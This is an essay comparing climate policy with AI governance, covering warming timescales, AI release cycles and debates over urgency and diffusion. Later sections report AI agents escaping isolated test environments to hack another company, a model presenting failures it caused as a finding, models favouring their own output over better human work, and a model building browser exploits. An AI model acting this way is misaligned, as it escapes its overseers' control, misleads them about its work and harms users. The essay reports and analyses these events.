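# Climate change and AI: how far lessons from a slow problem apply to a fast one

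## How fast the climate warms and how fast AI changes

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth and the resulting shifts in weather, oceans and ice. Gases from burning coal, oil and gas cause most of it. Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work, such as writing, programming and research, that until recently needed a person. People who think about how to govern AI often look to climate policy for a precedent. Both problems cross borders, and in both the people who profit from an activity can leave others to bear part of the harm. Governments adopted the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992, so there is a long record of treaties, targets and scientific panels to learn from, including their failures.

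Climate change and AI each move at several speeds, so the comparison between them depends on which speeds one picks. The usual objection to applying climate lessons to AI is that the climate warms over decades, while AI companies replace their best models within months. That is true, but it compares only one speed from each problem.

### From emissions to warming

Each step from burning coal to a warmer planet takes a different length of time. Emissions come first, and they can change within a year. In 2024 people released greenhouse gases equivalent to 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2), according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), a yearly update that follows the methods of the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC. About 43 billion tonnes of that was CO2 itself, nine tenths of it from fossil fuels and industry and the rest from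 deforestation and other land use. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil CO2 emissions will fall by about 0.4% in 2026 because the conflict in Iran has cut oil use. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects that higher emissions from land use will still raise total CO2 emissions, from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to 43.3 billion in 2026.

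CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere because much of it stays there for a very long time, so its concentration keeps rising even in years when emissions dip. The concentration averaged 425.6 parts per million in 2025, up from about 280 before industrialisation, and 15.6 parts per million of that rise has come since 2019.

With more greenhouse gas in the air, less heat escapes to space. Scientists call the change in the Earth's energy balance forcing, and measure it in watts per square metre. Forster and colleagues put the total human forcing at 3.10 watts in 2025, relative to 1750. Long-lived greenhouse gases contribute 3.58 watts, of which CO2 accounts for 2.37, and ozone adds about half a watt. Aerosols, fine particles that come mostly from the same fires and engines as the greenhouse gases, reflect sunlight and reduce forcing by 0.96 watts. They drop out of the air within days or weeks, so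 their effect changes quickly when emissions change. When new fuel rules for ships took effect in January 2020, sulphur dioxide from international shipping fell from 10.4 million tonnes to 2.0 million in a single year. The wider decline in sulphur emissions since 2019 has added roughly 0.1 watts of forcing, because aerosols now reflect less sunlight.

A warmer surface radiates more heat, which counteracts the forcing. The difference between the forcing and this extra radiation is the energy imbalance, the rate at which the planet is still gaining heat. It averaged 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 and 1.04 in 2006–2025. Between 1971 and 2018, about 91% of the surplus heat went into the ocean, 5% into land, 3% into melting ice and 1% into the atmosphere.

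That division explains most of the slowness. Water holds far more heat than air does, and the ocean warms from the top down. Its surface layer responds within years, but the deep water mixes with the surface over centuries. Ice sheets are slower still in places, because they are kilometres thick and lose ice mainly at their surfaces and edges. Sea level rises because warming water expands and melting land ice adds to it. Drawing on the latest update by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, 潘 (2026), in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*, reports that the rise has sped up from 2.4 millimetres a year in 1993–2002 to 3.9 millimetres in 2017–2026, and that the warming of the ocean is irreversible over centuries to millennia. Some sources, such as Indicators of Global Climate Change's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026), give a figure of about 1.8 millimetres a year,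 which matches the average since 1901 and is less than half the present rate.

Human-induced warming since 1850–1900 reached 1.37°C in 2025 (likely range 1.1 to 1.7°C). The observed temperature also includes natural swings, so a single year above 1.5°C does not mean that human-induced warming has reached that level. The observed temperature was 1.51°C above the 1850–1900 average in 2024, 1.39°C in 2025 and about 1.47°C in the first nine months of 2026, according to WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). A strong El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the tropical Pacific, has been pushing it up since August. Human-induced warming changes much more steadily. It rose by 0.27°C a decade over 2016–2025 (likely range 0.2 to 0.4°C), and at that rate it will reach 1.5°C around 2030.

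Surface warming would roughly stop once CO2 emissions stopped, contrary to the common belief that past CO2 has already committed the world to decades more of it. The ocean's slow uptake of heat would tend to keep the surface warming, but the ocean would also keep absorbing CO2, and the two effects roughly cancel. Scientists call any remaining warming the zero emissions commitment. Forster and colleagues add nothing for it in their central calculation, though its uncertainty could raise or lower their result. Surface temperature therefore tracks cumulative CO2 emissions fairly closely, while sea level keeps rising long after emissions stop.

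This near-proportional link makes it possible to calculate a remaining carbon budget, the CO2 that people can still emit while keeping warming below a given limit. Human-induced warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025, and gases other than CO2 will probably add another 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for CO2 under a 1.5°C limit. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so 0.16°C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. People emitted 213 billion tonnes in the second half of the decade, and the calculation sets aside 7 billion more for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. Allowing for rounding, that leaves the published budget of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C.

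At 2025 emission levels, the remaining carbon budget would last a little over three years. If 2026 emissions match the Global Carbon Project's projection, about 87 billion tonnes will be left at the end of the year. The budget could be some 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more than the budget itself, depending on how far countries cut methane and other non-CO2 emissions.

### How companies train, release and retire AI models

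A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model stops being one when enough better models are released, even if it hasn't changed. To make a frontier model, a company trains it on a vast amount of text and other data, often for months, adjusting billions of internal numbers called parameters until the model predicts the data well. The company then trains the model further on set tasks and on ratings of its answers. After testing the model, the company sells access to it through a chat application and through an API, which lets other firms' software send it requests. By then, work on the next model has usually begun.

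The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set a new top score: ten from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. A new top score came about every 53 days, with gaps ranging from 16 to 104 days. The period starts with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type.

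Counting record scores slightly overstates the pace. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by 0.29 points, far less than the uncertainty in its own score. Up to mid-August 2026, no model in the index had overtaken Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that took the lead in June. The slope of 14 points a year is probably the better measure.

The companies' release dates show much the same rhythm. Anthropic released Claude models on six dates in 2025 and on twelve in 2026 up to 9 November, according to a list kept by volunteers at endoflife.date. A companion list there has ten numbered versions of OpenAI's GPT, from GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, or one every 52 days. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Gemini 3 Pro that November and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, then three of its lighter Flash models between May and August. The lists include small,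 cheap models as well as frontier ones. Releases also bunch together. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) describes how Gemini 3 opened a run of announcements in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 followed within a week, and GPT-5.2 came 17 days after Opus 4.5.

AI companies also retire old models on a schedule. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires models to free capacity for new ones and gives at least 60 days' notice. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly a year, from 5 August 2025 to 5 August 2026. Anthropic says it has historically announced the retirement of most models about a year after their release. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, and will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after launch.

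OpenAI retires models from ChatGPT sooner than from its API. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but developers can use it through the API until April 2027. The extreme case is GPT-4, released in March 2023, which firms could still build on until October 2026, long after it had fallen far behind the frontier.

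### Four clocks in each field

GPT-4 stayed in use long after newer models came out, which shows that a new model does not replace the old one everywhere at once. Discussions of AI's speed often conflate four things that move at different rates. Capability is what a model can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Researchers track it with indexes like Epoch AI's, or by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Diffusion is the spread of a capability into use across firms, governments and households. Harm is the resulting damage, which can come from a single misuse on the day of release or build up over years, as job losses might. Law is the response of legislators, regulators and courts.

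Climate change has four clocks that roughly correspond to AI's: emissions, warming, damage and policy. Emissions resemble AI capability because both are where the trouble starts and where a company's or government's decisions have the most direct effect. Warming, like AI's diffusion, carries the change into the world. Damage includes floods, heatwaves and rising seas. Some of it follows soon after the warming and some comes centuries later, particularly where a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, passes a threshold. Policy includes both treaties and national law.

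| Clock | AI | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability / emissions | A new top-scoring model about every 53 days | 42.8 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025; 43.3 billion projected for 2026 |
| Diffusion / warming | Developers could use Claude Opus 4.1 for 1 year, GPT-4 for 3 years and 7 months | 0.27°C a decade |
| Harm / damage | No agreed rate: days for some misuse, years for effects on jobs | Sea level rises 3.9 mm a year, up from 2.4 mm in 1993–2002 |
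| Law / policy | EU AI Act: 3 years and 3 months from proposal (2021) to entry into force (2024) | 23 years from the UN convention (1992) to the Paris Agreement (2015) |

Some of these figures are indirect measures. How long an old model stays on sale is only weak evidence of how slowly its users switch to other models. The AI harm entry has no proper number because AI harm has no equivalent of the global temperature record, and people disagree about which harms to count.

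Much of the dispute over whether climate lessons apply to AI comes from comparing how fast the source of harm develops in one field with how fast the harm appears in the other. Comparing AI models that are replaced every two months with seas that take centuries to rise is one example. Climate change looks much faster when measured by emissions. In the sixteen months between GPT-5's launch and its shutdown, people emit about 58 billion tonnes of CO2, which is more than two fifths of the carbon budget for 1.5°C that remained at the start of 2026. People make the same mistake in reverse when they compare this year's emissions with the harm AI has done so far and conclude that AI can wait.

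Even in a like-for-like comparison, AI changes faster than the climate warms. Over the 53 days between one leading model and the next, human-induced warming increases by about 0.004°C, which is far too little to measure. The two also differ in how their effects come about. A tonne of CO2 warms the planet after a delay determined by physics, whatever people do next, unless someone removes it from the air. But an AI capability has no effect until somebody uses it or lets it act, and how long that takes depends on habits, prices, rules and sometimes criminals. Anyone estimating how fast AI is changing therefore has to decide how much weight to give the gap between what models can do and what people do with them.

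Some writers argue that AI capabilities are now advancing so quickly that treaties and targets like those used for climate change would come too late to matter. Others focus on the spread of AI into everyday use, which they expect to take decades, and conclude that ordinary regulation has time to work. A third group cites the history of delay on climate change and urges governments to commit early, before the costs come due and willingness to pay them declines.

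## The view that AI moves too fast for climate-style policy

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, made the best-known version of this argument in May 2023. He had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told Reuters that he did not want to "devalue climate change", which he called "a huge risk too", but thought AI "might end up being more urgent". His reason was that people know what to do about climate change ("just stop burning carbon"), but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Daniel 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*).

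A problem is urgent when the time left is short compared with the time the work will take. Hinton's reason for urgency is how long the work will take. If nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI system under control, researchers have to find a method before governments can require anyone to use it, so the effort has to start earlier. He also said the risk was close enough that people should be "working very hard right now". He called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and wanted AI development to continue, with comparable resources going into making it safe.

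The comparison makes climate change look easier to address than it has been. Governments adopted the UN climate convention 34 years ago, and the Global Carbon Project still expects total CO2 emissions to rise this year. Most of the work is replacing power plants, vehicles and furnaces, and getting people to pay for it. But climate policy has a known remedy, cutting CO2, while AI policy has no agreed quantity to cut. Knowing the remedy lets a government set a weak target now and a stronger one later, because every tonne avoided helps.

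### Statements from 2026

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made speed a main theme of his last year in office. In July he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of UN member states in Geneva, by warning that AI was advancing at "runaway speed". He said that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two, and that institutions built to govern "machines that follow commands" are not ready for "machines that decide". He added that some lines "cannot be uncrossed", and that the door to setting terms for AI "will not stay open long" (UN: *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

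Five days earlier Guterres had presented the first assessment by the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. He told governments "Do not wait" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel warned that AI is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC).

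In September Guterres compared AI directly with climate change, but he did not rank them by urgency. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reports that he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats" and spent nearly half of his remarks on AI. He gave the same list the next day to Lederer (2026), in *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks*, and again in his address to world leaders, which ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026) covered. He came closest to a ranking in a GZERO Media video clip, *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026), where he called AI the "most challenging" issue facing humanity, though this was a judgement about difficulty rather than urgency.

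In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argues that AI is advancing faster than society can absorb it. She describes a steep curve for AI models, which keep getting cheaper, more powerful and more widespread, above a gradual slope for society's capacity to absorb change. That capacity includes laws, schools and jobs, as well as people's ability to tell truth from simulation. She concedes that earlier industrial revolutions opened a similar gap, but a smaller one.

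She still proposes an AI agreement modelled on the 2015 Paris Agreement, with voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation. Because the United States and China do not trust each other, she would add independent testing and verification, which she takes from nuclear arms control. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a similar argument in October 2023. According to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, he said the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and "can't afford the same delay with AI", and suggested starting with a body similar to the IPCC.

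By October 2026 newspapers and newsletters were comparing climate change and AI as threats. On 12 October The Star published Chico Harlan's news feature *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). According to its summary line, one of the two had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation". That line describes attention, which can shift from one danger to another even if neither has changed. On the same day Steffen (2026), a futurist who writes about climate, argued in *Is AI digital coal?* that the two crises are similar in nature because in both, risks escalate out of sight while politicians deny them, until people suddenly recognise how much has changed.

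### Greater or sooner

One threat is greater than another if it would do more harm or is more likely to do it, and sooner if the harm would come earlier. People often merge the two claims, as in the reporting of Hinton's remark. Hinton had said "more urgent", but Fortune called AI "a bigger threat than climate change" in its headline and added in the article that climate change "doesn't compare".

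Jacob Coxon, a young researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off a wave of public alarm in September 2026, made both claims, about timing and about size, in one post. Ball quotes it in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and that no other human activity "poses this level of danger". Other statements make only one of the claims. A one-sentence open letter from 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and gave no date. The forum post *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* argues that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, is dangerous, AI safety should get priority because AGI "is coming faster".

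The kind of policy governments need depends on how soon a threat will arrive, not on how large it is. If AI were certain to threaten human survival, but not for a hundred years, it would be a greater threat than warming, yet a treaty that tightened slowly might be enough. If AI instead made it possible to shut down hospitals and power grids within three years, the damage might be much smaller than that from three degrees of warming, but a treaty that needed twenty years would come too late. So a person can consistently think that climate change is the greater threat and that AI needs faster policy.

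Which threat comes sooner also depends on which events one compares. Climate change is already doing harm, so AI cannot come sooner in that sense, and warming is on course to reach 1.5°C at about the time Coxon's decade ends. The forum post compares the arrival of AGI, a capability, with the worst climate tipping points, a kind of damage. It also raises the possibility that AGI will come late.

### The argument in steps

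The case against climate-style policy has three premises and a conclusion. Hinton, Guterres, Palacio and Hassabis each supply part of it, but none of them reaches the conclusion.

| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| AI could do catastrophic harm within years | How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been; how quickly people put new capabilities to use |
| Political institutions learn mainly from harm they can see | Whether governments acted on climate forecasts before the damage; what has moved them to act on AI |
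| That learning takes decades | Why climate policy came late and AI law lags; how fast society adapts |
| So a policy that starts weak and tightens gradually, as climate policy does, will tighten too late | Whether AI has points of no return; which climate institutions need slow change; how long AI deployments bind their users; whether policy can slow AI down |

The Paris Agreement came 23 years after the UN climate convention. If governments adopted a similar convention on AI today and moved at the same pace, they would reach the equivalent of the Paris Agreement in 2049. By then, companies would have released nearly 160 more record-setting models if they kept to the recent rate of one every 53 days.

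People who expect catastrophic harm within years rely mostly on the judgement of insiders. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%, and Hinton told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. They also have some direct evidence. In July about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to stay inside isolated test environments hacked into another company. The incident shows that agents can get past their limits, though it was far from a catastrophe. Guterres's figure from Geneva, a billion people in two years, is weaker evidence because it measures how many people have tried AI, not how it has affected them.

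The premise about visible harm looks the most doubtful. When governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, most of the damage it was meant to prevent lay in the future, so they were acting largely on a forecast. They acted weakly, which does support the premise. The alarm over AI in September 2026 did not follow a disaster either. Ball traces it to Coxon's resignation and suggests the resignation may have been the last straw after growing unease about AI. Within days, the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Forecasts can evidently start a political debate, but it is less clear whether they can produce binding law.

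The 23-year figure for the pace of learning comes from a single, slow case. The EU needed only about three years for its AI Act, and the UN's panel on AI delivered its first assessment a few months after Guterres announced its members. But the International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments, also warns that governance cycles are slow compared with AI development. Three years is much less than decades, but it is still too long if Amodei's six months is anywhere near right.

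Even if all three premises hold, they don't establish the conclusion. If AI causes a series of moderate accidents before a terrible one, governments could learn from the moderate ones, and a policy that tightened after each of them might work. That policy would fail if the first large harm were irreversible, or if it followed the first visible accident too closely for anyone to respond. Guterres's warning about lines that "cannot be uncrossed" therefore matters more to the argument than his figures on speed.

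The conclusion also applies to only part of climate policy. It is a reason not to start with weak rules and wait for damage to build support for stronger ones, but it is no objection to scientific panels, common measurements or regular reviews that run fast enough. Palacio's proposal is compatible with the conclusion if its commitments are strict from the start, but probably not if countries begin by choosing their own, as they did under the Paris Agreement.

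### Measured warming and forecast catastrophe

Many critics object to the comparison because thermometers around the world have recorded warming, while an AI catastrophe is only a prediction. Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, describes a community gathering a few weeks after devastating floods in Nepal and Tibet. Some people there had been calling contacts in the region and getting no answer. Others stood around a phone, excitedly discussing a meme about the 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

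Some critics add that many of the forecasters sell AI. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) calls talk of extinction a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with harms people already know about, and says it came just as opposition to data centres was growing. Ball thinks the industry has imposed the whole story, and that arguing about the probabilities means accepting the industry's terms. Steffen finds the climate parallel strong in other ways but thinks it fails on this point. He asks readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps. An oil company stood to lose from warnings about its product, but an AI company may gain from them because a product that could end the world sounds very powerful.

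That is a good reason to discount what AI executives say about their own products, but not enough to dismiss the forecast. Hinton and Coxon both gave up jobs at AI companies, and the members of the UN's panel serve independently of any company or government. Anyone who calls the warnings a sales pitch also has to explain the fall in AI share prices around the time of the September warnings. Lennard acknowledges the fall, but replies that the people who profit from AI would probably also profit from investment in AI safety.

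Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, also challenges the forecasts by listing earlier ones that failed. After the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. He had chemical weapons in mind, but armies almost never used them in the Second World War. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. This record should make anyone less confident in predictions of doom, but it is biased, because nobody would be left to record that a prediction of extinction had come true. Governments also took precautions against both dangers, including a 1925 treaty against the use of chemical weapons, so some of the forecasts may have failed partly because people took them seriously.

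The main reply to all these critics is that a forecast can justify action when waiting for a measurement would mean acting too late. If people can prevent a harm only by acting now, and acting now would work, they should act whenever the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss is greater than the cost of prevention. At Hubinger's 10%, it would be worth spending up to a tenth of the loss on prevention, and at 1%, up to a hundredth. But if clear signs of danger would appear while there was still time to respond, it may be better to wait for them and avoid spending money on a false alarm.

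The critics and the people who reply to them are therefore often arguing about different parts of the calculation. Mueller's failed prophecies and the executives' financial interests are reasons for a lower *p*, but they have no bearing on whether a warning would come in time. The reply doesn't establish *p*, which is a problem because when *L* is the end of humanity, even a tiny probability would seem to justify almost any cost. Climate scientists could avoid this problem by checking their forecasts against the temperature as it rose. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way, but the people who make one usually also predict which capabilities AI will gain along the way, and the public can see whether those predictions turn out wrong.

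## The view that AI changes society slowly enough for ordinary policy

Forecasters can be right about what AI models will be able to do and still be wrong about the effect on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast called *What 2026 looks like*. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls the forecast's technical predictions "eerily accurate". The predictions about society mostly got even the direction of change wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor think people should expect this, because in their view how fast companies improve AI is a poor guide to how fast it changes the way people live and work.

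Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set out that view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor, and they place their own expectations for AI's effect on jobs near the aggressive end of the range among economists. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, that would remake society by itself.

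### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path into society into four stages, each slowed by something different. The first is invention, in which researchers develop new methods and models, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Invention is moving quickly now, but systems that have to learn by acting in the real world, such as self-driving cars, gather experience only as fast as safety and money allow.

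Companies then turn the models into products, such as a code editor with a language model inside. In his slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products". A model that answers correctly nine times in ten does well in a test, but it may be useless to a customer who can't easily tell which answers are wrong.

Early adoption follows, as people learn what a product is good for and change their habits. In the last stage, adaptation, firms reorganise work around the technology, and legislatures, courts and professions change their rules. Adaptation is the hardest stage to speed up because many people have to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the disadvantages of not modernising have become obvious.

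The main historical example in *AI as Normal Technology* is the electrification of factories. Inventors had built electric motors by the 1880s, but factories became much more productive only in the 1920s, according to an online summary of the paper. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, arranged the machines in the order of the work and retrained their staff. An International Monetary Fund article (IMF, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam had also come late, only after 1830. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy for their gains to add much overall.

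If AI followed the factories' timetable, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, its large effects on productivity would come in the early 2060s. An AI treaty process as slow as the climate one would reach its equivalent of the Paris Agreement in 2049, more than ten years before those effects. Legislators would have time to pass a law, see how it worked and amend it, probably more than once.

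One weakness of the analogy is that electrification was expensive. A factory owner had to buy motors and wiring and often put up a new building, whereas anyone with a phone can use a new AI model on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has removed one source of delay. They think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because habits and organisations still take as long to change as before.

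They have kept to this thesis since 2025 but now give more weight to one exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop. In the 2025 guide they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to it, and conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 they had made the exception part of their main claim. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that sort, and told researchers to take the possibility seriously. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, to gather evidence on self-improvement and on the bottlenecks that slow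 AI's effects.

### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust counts of users, such as Guterres's billion in two years, that make AI look like one of the fastest technologies ever to spread. "Deployment is not diffusion", they write: a company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but how many of them use it, for how long and for what matters more. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

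That figure is from 2025 and no longer describes how people use AI. The use of reasoning models rose sharply after GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically. This product change removed a barrier that users had not overcome by themselves in a year. Near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

Surveys of AI at work are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but the association counted even minor uses, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

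Revenue is a better measure than the number of users, since few people keep paying for something they don't use. In October Stewart put annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal has since reported about $50 billion for OpenAI. The two companies' combined revenue is roughly a tenth of one percent of world output, which is small for a technology that is supposed to transform the economy, but very large for an industry that barely existed four years ago.

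Revenue also understates the growth in use, because prices are falling. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter over three years. At that rate, the same spending buys roughly 13 times as much of the same work each year as it did the year before. No other technology they looked at, including electricity, became cheaper so quickly.

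But high AI revenue doesn't require broad diffusion. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mostly from sectors where the most capable models pay for themselves quickly. Their benchmark covers sectors such as software engineering, finance and chip design, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Ordinary concerns such as data retention can also slow adoption. Anthropic keeps Claude Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that this rule had led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their employees' use of the model.

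The share of whole jobs that AI can do is still small but rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise may come from the software around the models, which the testers also improved.

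Anthropic's engineers have gone much further. The company reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September (Linford, 2026, *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*). In May the share was just over 80%. Each engineer now contributes more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. That doesn't make them 45 times as productive, since code can be long without being useful, and people still direct and review much of the work. But Anthropic reorganised its main activity in about two years, compared with forty years for the factories.

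Conditions at Anthropic were unusually favourable. The staff work for the company that makes the tool, automatic tests catch many of the errors, and no regulator has to approve the change. Hospitals, courts and schools have none of these advantages. The figure is therefore better evidence of how fast adaptation can happen under such conditions than of how fast it will happen elsewhere. It is also relevant to Narayanan's exception, because Claude writes some of the code for building the next Claude.

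### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure how close AI models are to doing its employees' jobs. In October it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results against the requirements it sets for its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

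Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as a failure, because someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a short output limit for the models it was studying that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

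*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for using AI to check AI.

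The results support what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the gap between models and products. They give weaker support to the claim that society changes slowly, because Epoch was not testing whether an organisation could adapt. Epoch was ready to hand over any task that a model did well enough, and the models fell short. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if models keep improving rapidly, but if shortcomings in the models are the main obstacle, the delay could end as soon as companies fix them.

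Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. So the finding that no model met the standard on any task depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. The chart task also suggests that adoption may come in jumps, because a model that meets 80% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix its mistakes, but one that meets all of them may not. The best average score rose by 17 points in about four weeks, if Epoch scored both rounds the same way.

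Meeting Epoch's standard would still not mean replacing most workers. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges the newest Claude "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

### Harms that need no diffusion

The 2025 guide says that AI's benefits and risks come from deploying it, not developing it. This is almost self-evident for benefits, since a medical model can't cure anyone until someone uses it. But some risks arise before deployment. In July 2026, agents running on models that OpenAI was still testing hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. They planned and carried out the attack by themselves, according to Fortune's September report (2026). No customer had yet adopted those models or reorganised its work around them.

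A single outsider with a capable model could also do a lot of damage. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 attack six versions of the Firefox browser, which has over 200 million users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it built working attacks for about $1,000 per version by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Slow diffusion makes this danger worse, because an attacker has to adopt the new model only once, while millions of people have to update their browsers to be protected.

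Epoch AI's count of cyber incidents has so far stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5, which suggests that criminals may face learning curves too. But a steady total is weak evidence about rare, very large attacks, which people who make this objection fear most.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection with an argument largely separate from slow diffusion. They argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a system the right goals. Control here means limits outside the model, such as restricted permissions and monitoring. They wrote in 2025 that this did not even seem "particularly hard". The July attack counts against that, because the isolation of the test environments was such a limit and it failed. The attack doesn't prove that control is impossible, since better engineering might have prevented it, but it does make their optimism harder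 to share.

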